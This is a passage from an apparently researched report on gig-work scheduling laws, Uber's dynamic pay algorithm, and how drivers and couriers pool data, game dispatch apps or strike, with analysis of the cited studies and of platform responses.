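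Some employers misunderstand Fair Workweek laws. *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* (Lambert and Henly, 2025) draws on interviews with managers at 139 Seattle worksites. Managers commonly believed they owed nothing if they asked for volunteers to go home early. Several posted two weekly schedules at once and thought this counted as two weeks' notice, although the first week began a few days later. Compliance lasted best where companies had built the rules into their scheduling and payroll software. Gap's on-call shifts likewise ended at once because its software no longer let managers create them.

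The right to refuse a change is harder to automate. Lambert and colleagues found that 51% of covered workers whose managers had asked them to work extra or different hours had refused at least once, compared with 44% elsewhere. Of the covered workers who refused, 85% reported at least one bad consequence, such as fewer hours or harder tasks. These are workers' own reports, and some may have lost hours because business was slow. But a manager can use that uncertainty to hide a punishment. If a worker turns down a Sunday shift and gets eight fewer hours in the next schedule, the cut may be illegal retaliation, but it looks the same as a cut made because of a weak forecast.

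Enforcement usually begins with complaints, but only 44% of covered workers in the survey had seen a poster about the law at work.

The largest settlement so far shows that public enforcement is valuable but slow. According to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025), Starbucks committed more than 500,000 violations at over 300 coffee shops. Bloomberg Government's *Starbucks to Pay $39 Million to End NYC Work Schedules Probe* (2025) reports that the company agreed to pay $35.5 million to about 15,000 workers, or roughly $2,400 each, plus $3.4 million in penalties and fees. Workers who had never complained were also eligible. But the investigation began after complaints in 2022, according to Virginia Business' *Starbucks to pay $38.9M in NYC worker settlement* (2025), so some workers waited more than three years for money they should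 have received in their next pay packet.

### Costs, hours and flexibility

Employers have argued that fair workweek laws raise labour costs and could lead to lower wages, reduced benefits or changes in hiring (Maurer, 2026, *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability*). Critics also expect managers to schedule fewer hours from the start. A 2022 working paper by Aaron Yelowitz supports this concern, finding that four of the laws raised the share of part-time work by 9 percentage points. Schneider and Harknett point out that Yelowitz's data don't accurately identify which workers are covered, partly because he assumes that people work in the city where they live. Schneider and Harknett aren't neutral, since their own studies found benefits from the laws, but the weakness they identify is serious.

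Most of the other studies reviewed find no overall loss of work from fair workweek laws. Records from three retail chains in Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles showed no fall in shifts or minutes worked, although new hiring fell by 12% in Philadelphia. The drop in hiring isn't necessarily a failure, because the laws require employers to offer extra hours to existing staff before they hire. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025) reports that New York's law did not hurt fast-food employment. Oregon's law had no overall effect, but some estimates showed small gains for men and losses for women. One suggested explanation is that managers considered men more reliable to schedule under the new rules.

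Poor compliance makes these results less reassuring. Only 31% of the New York fast-food workers Lambert and colleagues surveyed got two weeks' notice. If companies obeyed the law, the cost to employers and the benefit to workers could both be larger.

The objection about flexibility is stronger when workers want the change. New York's fast-food employers must pay extra even for a shift that someone is glad to take, so a manager may leave it unfilled. Seattle waives the payment when someone responds to a group message by volunteering to cover for a colleague who has called off work. Chicago waives it for some changes if the worker and employer agree in writing beforehand. These exceptions are sensible, but a worker may then have to prove who suggested the change, or that an agreement wasn't really voluntary.

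## How drivers investigated Uber's pay algorithm

Uber used to pay drivers in Britain by time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, so drivers knew what their work would pay. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pay, under which the app offers a sum for each trip and drivers can't see how Uber calculated it. Many suspected they were earning less. To find out, 258 of them obtained their own records under data protection law and let researchers at the University of Oxford analyse them together.

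### From a rate to an offer

Under Uber's old rates of, say, £1.25 a mile and 15p a minute, a passenger who travelled ten miles in half an hour paid £17. Uber kept 25% and the driver got £12.75. If Uber had recorded only eight miles, the driver could have pointed to the missing two. Under dynamic pay, the app might offer the driver £12 for the same trip and charge the passenger £19. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that Uber now varies the two amounts independently, based on the route, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors it hasn't disclosed.

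A driver who thinks £12 is too low for a trip has no published rate to compare it with, and so can't point to an error. Uber can also answer that the driver was free to decline. One driver who complained recalled Uber replying, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it." Drivers mostly object to a pattern over hundreds of trips, which an appeal about one trip can't reveal.

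### How the drivers got their data

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by former Uber driver James Farrar, made data access requests on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, which few drivers could have interpreted alone. The files had no trip number linking fares to payments, so the researchers matched the two by time. They removed names and contact details before the analysis.

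Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure. They valued calculating pay over all the time they were logged in and available, which the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 counts as work. Uber pays only from the moment a driver accepts a trip. The drivers also wanted to know about waiting because, as one pointed out, having every driver on the road at once costs Uber nothing.

The combined records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had Uber's own records, while outside researchers usually have to infer how a company's software behaves from what users see. Getting the records often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

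### What happened to pay

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue per hour on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

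The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, without deducting fuel, insurance or the cost of the car. Pay per logged-in hour fell by 14%, but pay per hour spent driving to or carrying passengers fell by only 3%, so most of the loss came from drivers spending a larger share of their time waiting. Dividing one hourly figure by the other suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53% afterwards. In most months since 2023, they spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

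Of the 114 drivers with monthly records covering both years, 21 earned more per hour and 93 earned less. Average hourly pay across the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although their published figures show a smaller one. Perhaps they adjusted only the overall figures for inflation.

The difference between the mean and the median helps explain why Uber and its drivers disagree about Uber's share of fares. Suppose Uber keeps 17% of a £10 fare and 29% of each of two £30 fares. Its mean share per trip is 25% and its median is 29%. It keeps 27% of the total, or £19.10 of £70, because it takes a higher percentage of the more expensive fares. The study found that Uber's share rose with the fare. Uber kept more than half of some fares, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

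This pattern helps explain why Uber's revenue per hour, after paying the driver, rose by 38%. But the researchers don't say whether they adjusted that figure for inflation. Inflation was high between the two periods, so the real increase may be much smaller. They also have no usable fare data from February 2022 to February 2023, because Uber changed the contents of one field in its records.

The finding on predictability is the weakest. The researchers trained a statistical model on more than 60 variables from one year's trips and tested how well it predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned about pay over the years may no longer help them.

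But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 when predicting 2023 pay, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. These scores would be surprising if the new prices bore little relation to the old ones. The scores vary so much with the training year that the collapse may partly reflect changes in Uber's records or an unstable model. A model trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, scoring 0.89. Uber's prices therefore seem to follow patterns that a researcher with data on thousands of trips can find, even if a driver can't.

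### Uber's reply and the limits of the study

Uber said it did not recognise the figures. BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber called some claims "totally false" and said its average weekly share had been stable for several years. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes Uber as saying that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. That total doesn't refute the study's findings, because it could rise if more people drove for longer while each earned less per hour. Uber could settle the question by publishing average pay per logged-in hour for all its British drivers.

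The 258 volunteers were a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. Their mix of men and women was similar to that in other data on drivers, and they were slightly younger, but they had all chosen to join a campaign group's scheme. Drivers whose pay has dropped have more reason to join, so the study may overstate the average fall. The researchers published their code and data, so others can at least check the calculations.

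It is also unclear how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall. Waiting accounts for most of the loss, and drivers at the workshop complained that Uber had recruited too many people, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. The evidence linking dynamic pricing to changes in Uber's share is stronger, because that share couldn't vary from trip to trip under a fixed commission.

### Why drivers need to pool their evidence

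Many drivers believe the app punishes them for declining rides. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* describes a survey by two American campaign groups in which 73% of drivers who had declined low fares said they then got fewer offers or only more low-fare ones. Uber disputes the groups' claims. A driver can't tell alone whether this is happening, because the number of offers varies from day to day.

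Suppose Amir accepts nearly every offer and gets 20 a day on average, while Beth declines low fares and gets 18. If offers arrive independently at a steady average rate, the daily totals follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The difference between their daily totals then averages 2 offers, with a variance of 20 + 18 = 38 and a standard deviation of about 6.2, so Beth would get more offers than Amir on roughly one day in three.

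Over n days, the average gap is still 2, but its standard error shrinks to √(38/n). The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move the average. Researchers often look for a gap of at least two standard errors, which here requires 2 = 2√(38/n), so n = 38. Amir and Beth would need 38 days of records, but 38 similar pairs of drivers could collect as much evidence in one day.

Even with that much data, they would have only about a 50% chance of seeing a gap that large, because the gap they measure is about as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. For an 80% chance, they would need about 75 days, or 75 pairs for one day.

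The calculation assumes that both drivers work the same hours in similar areas and that one driver's offers don't affect the other's. But if they wait outside the same station, Beth can't get a job that goes to Amir. Offers also come in bursts, such as after a concert. If that doubled the variance of the gap, Amir and Beth would need 76 days, and Uber might change its software before they finished.

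Pooling drivers' data reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct an unfair comparison. If selective drivers also tend to avoid the rush hour, data from a thousand of them would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Tools for pooling pay data

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool developed with a Colorado drivers' union that wanted to measure Uber's share of fares. The researchers first proposed asking passengers to scan a code and enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. The final tool retrieves trip records, including passenger prices, through Argyle, a company that gives third parties access to gig workers' pay data with the workers' consent.

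Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 rides, on which Uber kept an average of 30% of the fare. Drivers who answered a survey in the tool guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but it actually kept 33%. They considered 21% fair. Pooled data can therefore correct workers' beliefs as well as a company's claims, though this doesn't always help a campaign. The union found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80%, more useful than the average.

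Union organisers said data from FairFare helped them negotiate a Colorado law passed in 2024, though the researchers can't trace any particular clause to their data. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hail companies to show, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. By December 2025, FairFare held data on four million rides from over a thousand accounts, according to Schwarz (2025), *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*.

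In Seattle, Drivers Union used another source, drivers' tax records. These show how much money Uber keeps, since drivers have to deduct it as an expense. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), the union's report, calculates that the amount Uber kept per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024. That money covers Uber's expenses as well as its profit.

A pilot in Delhi was much less successful. For *Forced Volatility*, Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot where Blinkit grocery couriers could send screenshots of their pay. The researchers hoped to follow 10 to 12 workers at each of five warehouses, but couriers changed jobs often, and the chatbot couldn't offer them useful analysis until enough people had contributed. The team collected data on 41 orders and 23 records of weekly earnings.

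Distance and time together explained about 55% of the variation in pay per order, and time had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for distance. This fits couriers' complaints about unpaid delays at locked gates, but the sample is too small to show how Blinkit sets pay.

### How companies make it harder

Companies can obstruct this work by limiting the pay records they show workers, even if they never refuse a request for data. Blinkit shows couriers six months of past earnings, while its competitor Instamart shows one month and BigBasket shows two weeks. None of them shows the pay for each order. A courier who notices a fall in pay after three months may no longer have the earlier figures.

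Uber bars British drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024 it began showing drivers its average share of fares each week, but not its share of each fare. In 2025 it stopped publishing its worldwide share in its quarterly reports, according to *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025) by NELP, an American workers' rights group.

In Brazil, the start-up StopClub offers drivers an app that calculates how much they will earn from a trip before they accept it. Mercado&Consumo's *Cade vai apurar práticas da Uber que restringem ferramentas* reports that the competition authority opened an inquiry after StopClub accused Uber of restricting drivers' access to the app. Investigators closed the case, but the authority's tribunal agreed in July 2026 to review it, according to MLex's *Brazil CADE Tribunal to examine two complaints against Uber* (2026).

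### The collective claim over dynamic pay

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber must explain how it uses drivers' data to set prices. A foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange has since asked the Amsterdam District Court to stop Uber from using the data this way. The claim covers people who have driven for Uber in any of seven countries since December 2020. Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* puts their number at about 241,000.

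The foundation WIE International argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation breach Article 22 of the GDPR, and that Uber had no right to train its software on drivers' data. It wants Uber to destroy that data and compensate drivers. Oxera, an economics consultancy working for the claimants, provisionally estimates that 66.7% of the British drivers in its data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% lost an average of €7,508. These averages cover only the drivers who lost money, so they don't show how dynamic pay affected the typical driver.

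Uber rejects the claim, saying it doesn't adjust the price of a trip according to a driver's behaviour or use a history of accepted and rejected trips to personalise offers. The claimants point out that its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that Uber could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour. Both statements could be true. If the software sent low-paying trips mainly to drivers who tend to accept them, those drivers would earn less even though Uber had not personalised the price of any trip.

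Drivers will probably wait years for an answer. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026) reports that Dutch courts take an average of 554 days to decide whether a collective claim can go ahead. At that pace, a claim filed around September 2026 would get that decision in about March 2028. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) reports that the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in August 2026 that an appeal court had set too low a threshold for showing that an organisation represents the people it claims to. The foundation may therefore need to show more support from drivers.

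### Wage discrimination or useful flexibility

The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying workers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas based on data about them. Unlike the discrimination claims against Deliveroo and Glovo, this charge doesn't depend on a protected characteristic such as disability. Dubal compares such pay to gambling, because workers can't know how much their work will earn.

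The economic case for flexible pay is that trips of the same length aren't equally attractive to drivers. One may end at a busy station and another in an empty suburb, from which the driver has to return unpaid. If both pay the same, drivers will avoid the suburb and passengers there will wait. Uber says dynamic pricing lets it raise pay for the less attractive trips. Drivers allege that Uber also offers them less for the journey home, because its software predicts they won't want to return with an empty car.

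It matters whether pay varies with the trip or with the driver. Paying more for trips to unpopular destinations helps passengers get a car, while paying a driver less because they need the money mainly transfers income to the company. The Oxford study can't show that Uber pays drivers less for this reason. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more offers, which could mean that the software rewards acceptance or that people who accept more trips spend less time waiting.

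*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026), a study of a natural experiment at Lyft, supports leaving pay to the market. Drivers worked more hours and earned more, and the study suggests that earnings floors set by platforms could replace legal minimum pay. But drivers can earn more by working longer without their hourly pay rising. A voluntary floor also makes income more predictable, so its success doesn't justify keeping the pay formula secret.

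In May 2026 Britain's Trades Union Congress called for a ban on dynamic pricing (Partington, 2026, *Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on "dynamic pricing"*). A less drastic option would be to let fares vary but fix Uber's share of them again. Drivers would then earn more whenever passengers paid more, but Uber could no longer use revenue from expensive trips to raise drivers' pay on unattractive ones.

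### What disclosure would be enough

*Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, by the campaign group Privacy International, calls for a public register of every algorithm that affects workers, with its purpose, its inputs, their relative importance and a log of changes. It also says companies should tell workers which specific inputs determined each decision, or would have changed the result if they had been different. If the company used a score, it should also tell workers how many others in their area have a similar one.

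Drivers could use the register to find out whether Uber uses their past behaviour to set pay. The log would show the date of each change to the pay algorithm, so they could compare their earnings before and after it. An explanation of each offer would be less useful, because a driver can't check a statement like "We offered £12 because demand was low" without knowing what other drivers were offered.

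Privacy International's best proposal for this problem is a test version of the software that workers' representatives can use repeatedly. A union could enter the same trip thousands of times and change only the driver's record of accepting offers. If the price and the chance of getting the offer stayed the same, drivers would have good evidence that Uber's denial was true. If either changed, they would have evidence that the record affects it, which they couldn't get from screenshots, however many they collected. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to disclose their main parameters, but doesn't give workers a right to run such tests.

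Uber could repeat the objection it made in Amsterdam about competitors and fraudsters, but Privacy International would accept access only for workers' representatives and recognised researchers under contract. A regulator would have to confirm that the test version matched the software in use. Drivers would still need to see the passenger's price and their own pay for every real trip, as in Colorado.

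## How couriers and drivers game the dispatch system

Drivers may need months of pooled records to show how an app sets their pay, so a courier who wants a better order tonight may try to influence the software instead. Couriers can fake their location, turn down low-paying jobs until the pay rises, or log off at the same time as others so that the app detects a shortage.

Some of these tactics are fraud, while others only use choices the contract allows. Few work for long, because platforms look for them and change their systems. The changes usually apply to every courier, including those who never used the tactic.

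### Faking locations and sharing accounts

Dispatch software generally offers an order to couriers near the restaurant, so a courier who fakes a phone's location can collect offers from somewhere else. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers of food and grocery delivery platforms for *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, and one manager described couriers who got paid this way. The platforms responded by updating their apps and comparing the phone's GPS position with its Wi-Fi or mobile connection. One platform planned to make couriers scan a code at the restaurant. Faking a location hurts other couriers most, because someone actually waiting outside the restaurant loses the order.

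Manipulating availability can be less harmful. Uber's destination filter gives drivers trips in the direction they are already heading, and Uber limited it to two uses a day. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, by Jiang, Wiener and colleagues, quotes a forum post by a driver who used it "many times every day" by turning it off and going offline a few minutes before arriving, so that the use didn't count. Passengers going the other way might have waited a little longer, but nobody paid for a service they didn't get.

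Couriers also share accounts, and platforms use selfie checks to catch them. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers in and around Delhi and in Bengaluru, two of whom described errors in these checks. One said the check failed to detect a friend who sometimes worked under his ID. Another said the platform penalised him for not wearing the company T-shirt, although he had worn it in his selfie.

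### Declining cheap orders together

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos delivered for DoorDash, an American food delivery company, in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. They noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to reject any order that paid less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021) reports that the group had 40,000 members, who said they had raised pay across the country, though there was no reliable way to check this.

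In instructions quoted by VICE, the group told members that declining an order raises the pay "for the next driver". Members who declined therefore gave up the job without getting the higher offer, in the hope that other drivers would later do the same for them.

An invented example shows how many drivers have to cooperate. Suppose the app offers an order for $3 and adds 50 cents after each refusal. Eight drivers in a row must refuse before the offer reaches $7. If 90% of the drivers nearby hold out for $7 and the rest accept anything, the chance of eight refusals is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the average order pays about $5.56. If only half hold out, the chance falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, and the average order pays about $3.50. The drivers who accept anything also benefit, because earlier refusals have often raised the price before the order reaches them.

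This may explain why the group was so strict. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, and some drivers called the group toxic. Josie Lindström, a former moderator who claimed to have suspended hundreds of people, told Bloomberg, "It has to be all of us, or it doesn't work." But moderators couldn't suspend drivers outside the Facebook group, and Veena Dubal pointed out that DoorDash could pay bonuses to attract new drivers, who wouldn't know about the campaign.

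Drivers who act collectively have little or no leverage when there are too many of them for the work available, according to *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The paper suggests that drivers take shifts, presumably because fewer would then compete for each order. But they would have to stay home on evenings when they could be earning.

DoorDash said drivers were free to reject orders, but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries. The objection is reasonable, since the customer would wait another four minutes if each of the eight drivers in the example took 30 seconds to refuse. DoorDash encouraged drivers to accept at least 70% of offers by giving those who did "Top Dasher" status. It also hid part of the tip on some orders, so drivers couldn't tell which were worth refusing. The driver blogger Doug H, in *DoorDash can pause or end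 your Dash for low acceptance rates* (updated in June 2026), reports that the app had begun to end the sessions of drivers who declined several orders. Previously, it had paused their sessions for five minutes.

### Influencing ratings

Workers try to influence the customers who rate them. A 2022 study of online platforms by Lindsey Cameron and Hatim Rahman, which Jiang and colleagues summarise, found that workers managed their interactions with customers and asked for favourable ratings. A driver who asks for five stars may have given excellent service, but if most drivers ask, the ratings partly measure willingness to ask, and a shy driver looks worse than an equally good colleague.

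Customers can game ratings too. Williams and Rani (2026) report in *Resilience through resistance* that some customers give a low rating to avoid paying for a trip. They also note that major freelance platforms sometimes let their top-rated workers remove or hide a bad rating. Newcomers may not have that option, even though one unfair rating does them much more damage.

### Logging off to raise prices

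Many apps raise pay when there are too few drivers in an area. Drivers can exploit this by logging off together, waiting for pay to rise and logging back on. Platforms have responded by limiting how far pay can rise. A manager in Dasgupta and colleagues' study said that their company capped the fee for any order at £45. If couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, the company told the customer that no riders were available. The cap also applies to a courier who never manipulated pay and would otherwise have earned more than £45 for a long trip in a storm.

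Workers can also log off in open protest, which is a strike rather than gaming. Kumar and Narayanan saw one in Delhi among quick-commerce workers, who deliver groceries within minutes. They switched off their IDs and stopped taking orders because, they said, the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some workers whose pay hadn't changed joined them. The company raised payouts, and the strike ended. The researchers don't name the company or date the strike.

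Workers log off in the app the same way whether they are on strike or protesting without explanation, but in a strike the company knows what they want. Without an explanation, it may not realise that they are protesting. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that the company might assume a competitor was paying more.

Strikes are also riskier for individual workers. Inc42's *Blinkit Delivery Partners Strike Over Pay Reduction; Services Disrupted In Delhi, Mumbai* reports that Blinkit allegedly blocked up to 30 workers' IDs during a 2024 strike and restored them after it ended. In April 2025, workers in Varanasi alleged that Blinkit had made them sign an agreement before it would unblock their IDs. They said the agreement allowed the company to act against them if they protested again, according to Choudhary (2025), in *India*.

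A strike may cost the company little. Blinkit told ThePrint that a strike in Delhi in April 2023 had reduced its revenue by 1%. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that the company had lost "13k" to a strike before Valentine's Day and called it "peanuts". Even so, managers worried about bad publicity and investors' reactions. Another manager said that a strike required people to find out what was wrong because "no automated system can fix it".

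### How platforms find and close loopholes

Most research on gaming relies on workers' accounts, so Dasgupta and colleagues' interviews with managers are especially useful. They conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers between July 2023 and April 2024. The managers had worked for ten platforms between them. Twelve still worked for a platform, and five had left within the previous two years. Most of the 89 people the researchers first approached didn't take part, so those who agreed may have been unusually open. The managers' claims about their companies' success are also unconfirmed by internal records.

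Managers often discovered a tactic by luck, sometimes a week or two after it began. They might notice that one courier had completed an implausible number of orders, or that several customers had complained about the same person. They then had to work out whether the cause was a software error, fraud or a protest. Their response also depended on their company's growth plans. One manager said that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud but "nobody cared" because the business was growing. Another described conflicts between the fraud team and country managers, who wanted more orders.

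This inconsistency is unfair even to couriers who break the rules. If a company ignores a trick for a year and then starts blocking people for it, couriers may reasonably have thought it was acceptable. Some platforms now send a notice and a warning before they block an account temporarily, and block it permanently only if the behaviour continues. That gives couriers a chance to stop, but a warning doesn't help someone the software has wrongly accused unless a person will hear their side.

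Dasgupta and colleagues argue that workers who exploit loopholes become unpaid testers for the platforms. The workers find weaknesses, and the company fixes them and tightens its control over everyone. The fee cap and extra location checks support this, but the comparison to unpaid testers is slightly overstated, since some couriers made good money before the company closed the loophole. Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest that workers may become less able to game the system over time. That is plausible, but interviews from a period of less than a year are weak evidence of a long-term trend.

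They expect strikes to be more likely than secret tactics to lead to talks, because a strike makes a demand the company can respond to. The Delhi strike fits this, although the pay rise there may not have lasted. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the drivers' side. Co-author Martin Adam told the University of Göttingen in an interview that open challenges can have more lasting effects, especially when they contribute to new regulations.

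### Why a losing game can still be enjoyable

Cameron (2024), in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, asked why many ride-hail drivers like working for an algorithm. Her seven-year qualitative study found that some drivers generally followed the app's suggestions, while others manipulated the information they gave it. She concluded that both approaches made drivers feel skilful and led them to put effort into what the company wanted. For example, a driver who declines several rides in a row to push up the price has the satisfaction of outsmarting the app, but also stays online, which Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton is one of the company's main objectives.

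Burawoy made a similar argument about factory "work games", which Cheon and Erickson compared with the tricks in Amazon's warehouses. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) doubts that his argument applies to AI at work, because algorithmic management relies on close surveillance and decisions that workers can't understand. Both may be partly right, since a driver can enjoy predicting when prices will rise and still resent the surveillance. But Cameron's findings are a good reason not to treat drivers' enjoyment as evidence that their pay or the rules are fair.

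The enjoyment may also depend on whether the tactics work. Jiang and colleagues used software to help select and sort 21,047 posts about drivers' tactics from almost 980,000 written on an Uber drivers' forum between January 2015 and August 2021. They also conducted 22 interviews with 18 American drivers and studied 275 notes on app updates. A panel of 15 drivers then commented on their conclusions.

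One of the drivers interviewed worked full-time for Uber from 2015 to 2021. After Uber cut fares, the driver learned from other drivers how to predict where prices would surge, waited there with the app off, and logged on when the surge began. This brought in a decent income for a while. Then Uber changed the system and stopped showing the real-time information the tactic depended on. The driver couldn't find another tactic that worked, trained for a different job and quit.

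This is only one person's story, and forum users probably take more interest in tactics than most drivers do. But Jiang and colleagues found that other drivers went through the same general cycle of assessing their situation, looking for ways to improve it, trying one and reassessing. Besides gaming the app, some reduced their dependence on Uber by working for several companies, and others complained or protested openly.

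### Does publishing the rules invite gaming?

Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that workers would exploit the rules if they knew them. The surge driver's experience partly supports this, since the tactic stopped working when Uber withheld the information it relied on. But honest drivers also lost information they could have used to find where passengers needed cars.

Whether it is safe to publish a rule depends on the easiest way to satisfy it and on who pays if someone cheats.

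| Rule | Easiest way to satisfy or exploit it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A courier must enter the customer's handover code | Hand over the food | Hardly anyone |
| A courier must be near the restaurant to get an order | Wait nearby, or fake a location | Couriers who are really there, if others cheat |
| The fee rises after each refusal | Refuse | The company, which pays more, and the customer, who waits |
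| The company investigates detours longer than 2 km | Take slightly shorter detours | Passengers |
| Couriers who accept more orders book shifts earlier | Accept every order, even on icy roads | The courier |

The handover code is the best evidence against a general policy of secrecy. Every courier knows about it, but that doesn't help anyone cheat, because the easiest way to get the code is to deliver the food. A manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that using the codes more often had cut the rate of false delivery reports by 90%. Couriers do have to spend a little more time at each door.

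A company can often redesign a rule to make it safe to publish. Paying by the mile gives drivers a reason to take longer routes, but the company can remove that reason by calculating the distance from a map before the trip. An exact threshold for investigating detours is harder to publish safely, so the company might disclose only the main factors and their weights, as the Amsterdam court required of Uber. Keeping the rule on accepting orders secret mainly hides a bad incentive. If couriers knew how much a refusal would count against them, they could at least object that the company was rewarding them for riding on ice.

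Secrecy is also unlikely to stop determined cheats. The surge driver said that people shared tactics in private groups because company employees might read the open forums. Drivers in those groups could therefore learn how to manipulate the system, while a driver outside them might not know why their offers had stopped coming.

Where companies don't publish their rules, workers have to judge rumours. Fortune (2026) reported in January that an anonymous Reddit user had claimed a delivery app used a hidden score to identify drivers who readily accepted low-paid orders, then stopped showing them better offers. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, replied that the post wasn't about DoorDash, and nobody verified the claims. Drivers risked turning down work for no reason if they believed the rumour, or losing money if they wrongly ignored it.

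Honest couriers also suffer when a company mistakes them for cheats. One manager told Dasgupta and colleagues that fraud in a healthy business would be below 1%. At such a low rate, even an accurate check produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 deliveries are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest deliveries. It will flag 90 fraudulent deliveries and 198 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

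If the company acts only when a second, equally accurate check also flags the delivery, it will catch 81 of the frauds and wrongly flag about four honest deliveries. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Dana's three flags, for example, all came from the same tower block, so the second and third added little evidence of fraud.

### Who gaming leaves out

Williams and Rani, who work for the ILO, found that workers often turned to informal resistance, such as gaming the system, because they faced serious barriers to challenging a platform formally. They reviewed a decade of research and ILO surveys from 2017 to 2023, covering drivers, couriers, freelancers and domestic and beauty workers, including many in developing countries. In the ILO's surveys, 19% of app-based taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers had been deactivated. In another study they cite, 43% of drivers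 said bonuses had become harder to earn because the requirements kept changing.

Other workers' experiences make it plausible that better appeals would reduce gaming, though a review like this can't show that they would. When Levy declined a $3.50 order, DoorDash's app displayed a list of reasons to choose from, and "not enough money" wasn't on it. Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees found chat support useful for urgent problems during a delivery, but when they complained about penalties, pay or blocked accounts, they might wait indefinitely or get no explanation. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Cameron calls for an appeals process and a human in the loop.

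Better recourse wouldn't stop all gaming. Some managers in Dasgupta and colleagues' study described couriers who worked with restaurants to profit from fake orders, and an appeal form probably wouldn't have deterred those couriers. But a courier who declines 20 orders to get a fair price might prefer to negotiate, and one who shares tips on avoiding unfair penalties might prefer to have the penalties removed.

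Gaming is a poor substitute for recourse because it helps only the workers who can do it. Jiang and colleagues found that drivers differed in how well they understood the algorithm, whether they had other sources of income, and how easily they could make the company listen. Adam warned that a lack of resistance therefore doesn't mean workers agree with the system. In India, couriers with poor digital skills often depended on experienced colleagues to learn the app, so they were unlikely to find its loopholes.

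A driver's ability to turn down low offers also depends on time and money. Levy declined about 99% of his offers and still found enough good ones to stay busy, but a driver who needs $60 by tonight may have to take a $3.50 order.

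## Negotiating the rules: delivery platforms in China and firms in Germany

A courier who finds a way around a dispatch app's rules may get a better order, but the rules stay the same for everyone else. Workers can also try to change the rules through representatives who negotiate with the company. In China, the official trade union federation had signed agreements on pay, penalties and algorithms with 18 large platforms by November 2026. In Germany, a works council can stop an employer from using monitoring software until both sides agree on the terms.

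### How riders' own speed shortened their deadlines

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food delivery that spread widely online. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* summarises its main finding, that the two dominant platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, kept shortening delivery times. To meet them, riders ran red lights, rode against traffic and sprinted up staircases. In Chengdu, 196 accidents involving delivery riders killed or injured 155 people in the first seven months of 2018.

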